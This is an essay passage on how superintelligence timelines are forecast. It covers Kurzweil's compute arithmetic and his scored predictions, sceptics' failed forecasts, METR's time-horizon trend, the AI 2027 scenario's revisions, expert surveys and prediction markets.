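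Others suspect the companies' motives. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who in 2023 accused some chief executives of wanting regulation because it would protect them from new competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. A leading company benefits from rules that stop others from catching up. That would be a reason to write the rules carefully, but it has no bearing on whether people can slow AI down.

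A law restricting AI would not depend on the companies' goodwill. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses determinist thinking about AI using a video that Senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025, "AI could wipe out the working class". In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason objected that the act would make some of today's AI illegal, which shows how hard it is to define a banned technology before anyone has built it.

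Such a ban would work like the penalty in the prisoner's dilemma, but only where American law applies. It would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are among the leaders, but not developers in China. Vinge's objection that bans merely let somebody else get there first would therefore apply to the Chinese developers. The time gained would depend on how far behind they were, and on whether their government agreed to a limit that both countries could check.

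## From a trend to a date for superintelligence

A pause or a ban is useful only if it comes before the technology it is meant to prevent, so people who argue about slowing AI want to know when superintelligence might arrive. Many forecasters estimate the date from a trend in four steps.

1. Choose something to measure, such as computing power per dollar.
2. Extend its past growth into the future.
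3. Choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain.
4. Assume that a machine that crosses the threshold will be superintelligent, or will soon lead to one that is.

Historical data help mainly with extending the trend. The forecaster has to supply the rest, including the threshold for superintelligence, and a poorly chosen one can shift the date by decades even if the trend continues exactly as before.

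### Kurzweil's route to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil measured computing power in calculations per second for $1,000. For the threshold, he estimated in 2001 that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023 and about a thousand times as much by 2030. He dates human-level AI to 2029, when he expects a computer to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which.

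The date 2045 comes from a further calculation in *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil expected that by then $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all human brains combined on the lower estimate he used in that book. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing at that price, each year's purchases would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He considered this change profound enough to call the singularity, but the calculation gives no reason to choose a billion as the threshold. If he had chosen a million, the same curve would have given a date several years earlier.

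Computing power per dollar is already far behind this schedule. If it keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the recent pace in Epoch AI's figures, then around 2037 $1,000 will buy as much computing power as Kurzweil estimated for one brain, and around 2092 it will buy 10^26 calculations per second. How far an error in the brain estimate would move Kurzweil's dates depends on the doubling time. He thought even a very large error would move them by only a few years. A thousandfold error is ten doublings, which take ten years at one doubling a year and seventeen at the recent pace.

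Kurzweil knew that fast hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected to get the software by copying the brain's design, eventually by scanning the brain with robots the size of blood cells, which he thought would be practical by 2030. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, object to forecasts that go straight from Moore's law to AI. They distinguish "grind", which takes a fairly predictable amount of work and money, from insight, which nobody can schedule. A hardware trend can be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive only if all the remaining work is grind, and forecasters often don't argue that it is.

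The 2029 date has held up better than the reasoning behind it. AI companies could train models on many thousands of chips at once, so they didn't wait for a $1,000 computer to match a brain, and they got the software by training neural networks on human writing. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges who talked for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's test is much longer, so this result doesn't settle his prediction. But even if he is right about 2029, that will only weakly support the law of accelerating returns, because its date for the hardware was more than a decade too early.

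### Scoring Kurzweil's earlier predictions

Kurzweil has a longer public record than most forecasters. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. They counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. A separate group of volunteers on the website Youtopia rated the predictions much more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers.

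| Share of ratings | 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 65% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 13% | 10% |

Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions as correct in one assessment of his own record, and 127 of 147 in another. Armstrong called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He considered the forecasting acceptable because many of the predictions were so specific that a random guess would almost never have been right.

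These percentages are not the probability that Kurzweil is right about 2029. The score depends on how the assessor divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, one ambitious and one nearly trivial. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend in computer chips, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

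All the volunteers agreed that five of the predictions for 2019 were false, and most of those were about virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images of the other person. Kurzweil did better on software such as speech recognition and translation, though some of it arrived late. His prediction that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely was false in 2019, but a pandemic made it true a few months later. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person, and nobody could have used a trend in computing power to predict when they would change their minds.

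Other early advocates of the singularity have a mixed record. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2001, and nobody did. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, so his forecast has four years left. Recent progress makes 2030 look much more reasonable than it did in 2010, but his range was 25 years wide, so even a correct forecast would not show that he had found the right law.

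### Sceptics whom AI has overtaken

Predictions that AI would stall have also failed. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy and suggested that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do. He was right that ambiguous language would be very hard for the methods of the time, and that early success on small problems was a poor guide to progress on large ones. But he treated the limits of those methods as limits of digital computers, which now translate between languages and write working programs.

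In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He was right that language models would keep making things up, but they still became far more capable over the next four years.

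Some critics argued that machines could never match human reasoning. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued this from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Lucas thought that a human mathematician could see the truth of such a statement, so the mind could not be a machine. Armstrong and Sotala point out that this assumes a real computer program behaves like an ideal reasoner that knows every consequence of its axioms. Real programs make mistakes and work around them, as people do. Nobody has shown that a person could recognize the equivalent statement about their own mind.

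The same paper used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could schedule. Because the problem was so old, they suspected it was not about to be solved. A mathematician using Claude proved it 14 years later. This supports their point about insight, since hardly anyone in 2012 would have picked the right year, but it also shows that a solution nobody can date may still come soon.

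The sceptics made much the same mistake as the enthusiasts. Dreyfus extrapolated from the failures of one set of methods, and Kurzweil from the growth of one measure of computing. Such extrapolations leave out how much money people will put into a problem and whether someone will find a new way to solve it.

### Forecasting within a lifetime

A common explanation for optimistic dates is that forecasters want to live to see the event. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT collected predictions by people who expected to copy their minds into computers. She found that the dates roughly matched the years when the predictors would turn 70. Kevin Kelly later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

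Armstrong and Sotala tested it on a database of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. For 55 of them, they could compare the predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala found weak evidence of a different habit, predicting AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to make the work seem important but far enough away that the predictor won't be embarrassed if it doesn't arrive. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 placed its arrival between 16 and 25 years ahead.

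Their test rules out a strong tendency to predict that AI will arrive near the end of the forecaster's own life, but not a milder preference for any date within it. An optimist of thirty can predict that AI will arrive when they are fifty and still have decades to spare. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so his dates do not fit Maes's pattern well. Even when a forecaster has an obvious motive, the forecast still has to be checked.

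More worryingly, Armstrong and Sotala found that experts did no better than anyone else. Their dates were often fifty years apart and looked much like those of journalists and amateurs. Experts learn to predict well when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had had that feedback.

### How METR measures progress

METR's time horizon provides some of that feedback, because it compares AI with people at work instead of comparing chips with brains. METR times skilled people on software tasks of different lengths, then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the model's success rate. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, though it may finish them much faster.

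METR's first dataset, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) combined old and new measurements and found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

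The trend has surprised even people who work with it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra describes a forecast she made when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. The next model from the same company came out two and a half months after the last and scored about 12 hours, so she raised her estimate to more than 100. The November figure is close to her first estimate, but METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the figure does not show which estimate was better.

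Suppose that superintelligence, or something close to it, requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one year of full-time work. Going from 27 to 2,000 hours takes log₂(2,000/27), or 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 22 months, until October 2028. At seven months per doubling, it takes about 43 months, until the middle of 2030.

How much the date moves under other assumptions depends on whether they change the level of the horizon or its rate of growth.

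| Assumption | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | October 2028 |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | February 2029 |
| The true horizon is 33 times shorter | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes seven months | July 2030 |
| Companies pause for two years, then continue at the fast pace | October 2030 |
| 33 times shorter, with seven-month doublings | June 2033 |

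The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be off by about that much in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

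Naam (2026) makes a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. If the real horizon grew as fast as the extrapolated one, a 33-fold gap would delay the 2,000-hour mark by only 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

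Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Getting from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which is reassuring for forecasts that start from 27 hours. But extending the line to 2,000 hours assumes that the relationship holds for tasks far longer than those in the data.

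### Why a long horizon is not superintelligence

The 2,000-hour threshold is arbitrary, and a system could pass it without being superintelligent. It might still fail half the time. It would also have shown its ability mainly on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning because a computer can mark millions of attempts automatically. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where automatic marking is possible, and warned that progress elsewhere might not have sped up as much.

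Much of research can't be checked against an answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models are improving on such tasks too, according to Kinniment and colleagues, but nobody has measured a trend for them as long or as clear as the one for software.

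Task length is also a poor measure of difficulty. A year of routine bookkeeping takes about 2,000 hours, and so might finding the idea that solves a famous problem. An AI that could do a year of a competent programmer's work would still be far short of superintelligence. But AI has already solved mathematical problems that defeated the best mathematicians for decades, so the horizon can understate what a system can do in one field and overstate it in another.

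A horizon of 2,000 hours would still matter a great deal. If AI could do most of the engineering in AI research, companies might use it to develop the abilities it lacked. The forecast would then depend on how well that feedback worked, not just on METR's trend line.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known forecast that includes this feedback. In the scenario, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company in 2027, then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within the year. The AI Futures Project has since compared the scenario with actual events and revised its forecasts several times.

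*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. Before accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff, they calculated that at the 65% pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

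Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had by then moved his median date for an "automated coder" to late 2029. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought his date forward to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. But he had also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one year, at an 80% success rate. At 4 months per doubling, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months.

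In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite one does. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their engineers. By then Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a more advanced system, a "superhuman AI researcher", would arrive before 2029. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

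Three months later METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the authors' model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

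This is a large change to make because of a single study, especially since METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The authors say the METR study influenced them more than any other source. But they give results from several methods, which helps to show what the new date depends on. Extending the recent pace, with no further speedup from automation, gives July or September 2027. Extending engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The full model, which includes feedback and matches METR's estimate for November, gives February 2027.

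Feedback therefore brings this milestone forward by only five to seven months compared with extending the recent pace, and part of that difference comes from the full model's higher starting estimate of AI's research judgment. Feedback has a much larger effect on what happens after the milestone. Most of the disagreement about 2027 is over whether the recent pace will continue and what a superhuman researcher has to be able to do.

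Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes the same distinction. He takes METR's study as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The study greatly raised his estimate of the first link. It was weaker evidence about the second, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still hold back a much larger workforce, even if it had not held back a doubling of speed.

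### Surveys and markets

A panel of experts gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert forecast was 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, said 2047.

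This milestone is similar to the automation of all white-collar work, which the AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds of happening before 2028. The two forecasts are therefore about twenty years apart on similar questions. Some of the gap comes from timing, since the panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's study of Anthropic. The word "every" also contributes, because a respondent might expect AI to surpass most lawyers and programmers by 2030 but think that one difficult occupation will take decades longer.

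The rest probably reflects different views of momentum. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development will estimate how long the remaining work would take at today's pace, then shorten the estimate. Someone who expects bottlenecks will see the same progress in programming and still allow a long time for occupations that depend on trust, experience or slow feedback. A median date does not show which assumption a respondent made, so surveys would be more useful if they also asked about the steps in between. Superforecasters also have less of an advantage here than their title suggests, because nobody has a record of predicting events like this twenty years ahead.

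Traders in forecasting markets lose money when they are wrong, which is an advantage, but market prices can understate how likely traders think a distant event is. Suppose a contract will pay $1 at the end of 2040 if superintelligence exists by then, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Even a trader who is certain it will exist should pay only about 58 cents today. A trader who expects superintelligence to make money worthless, or to kill everyone, has little reason to buy at any price. Forecasting sites that award points for accuracy avoid the interest problem, but they still need a definition of superintelligence that everyone will accept when the question is resolved.

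### A forecast without a law of progress

A forecaster can ask what has been driving a trend and how long it can continue, without assuming a law of progress. Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining a different history and asking whether the trend would have survived. To them, Moore's law seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. METR's trend is much younger, and it depends on a handful of companies continuing to spend more on a few training methods.

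The blog post *METR Time Horizons* bases its forecast on these inputs. Early in 2026 its author calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributed the change to reinforcement learning. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% of its computing power to 50% gets a fiftyfold increase without buying more chips. After that it can at most double the share again, so further growth has to come from more chips or better methods. The author therefore expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. This forecast can be tested because it gives a reason and a date. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

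A forecaster would next need measured returns to AI research. The estimates are so uncertain that an honest forecast has to allow for a feedback loop that either speeds up or fades. The forecaster also needs to name each bottleneck and identify a sign that it is going away. For research judgment, the sign might be that METR's staff start to use evaluations designed by AI. For computing power, it might be that a company with a fixed number of chips keeps making faster progress as its AI researchers multiply.

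A forecast should also account for decisions to slow or stop AI development. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, which is reasonable as long as readers remember that the forecast depends on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is among those most alarmed by METR's findings, but he also writes that governments could stop the laboratories or that the laboratories could choose to stop. Anyone who wants an overall probability has to estimate how likely such decisions are.

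For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance that the 3.6-month doubling continues, 35% that it returns to seven months, and 25% that companies pause for two years and then resume the fast pace. With the dates in the table and no allowance for errors in the level, the chance of a 2,000-hour horizon is 40% by the end of 2028 and 75% by the end of July 2030. These percentages are invented and leave out many possibilities, such as a complete halt or faster growth. The forecaster would also need a separate estimate of how long it would take to get from that horizon to superintelligence.

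A forecast like this can change as evidence comes in. By November 2027, the fast pace would bring the horizon to about 270 hours and the seven-month pace to about 90. That difference is large enough for METR to detect if it can build tasks that long and find people willing to do them.
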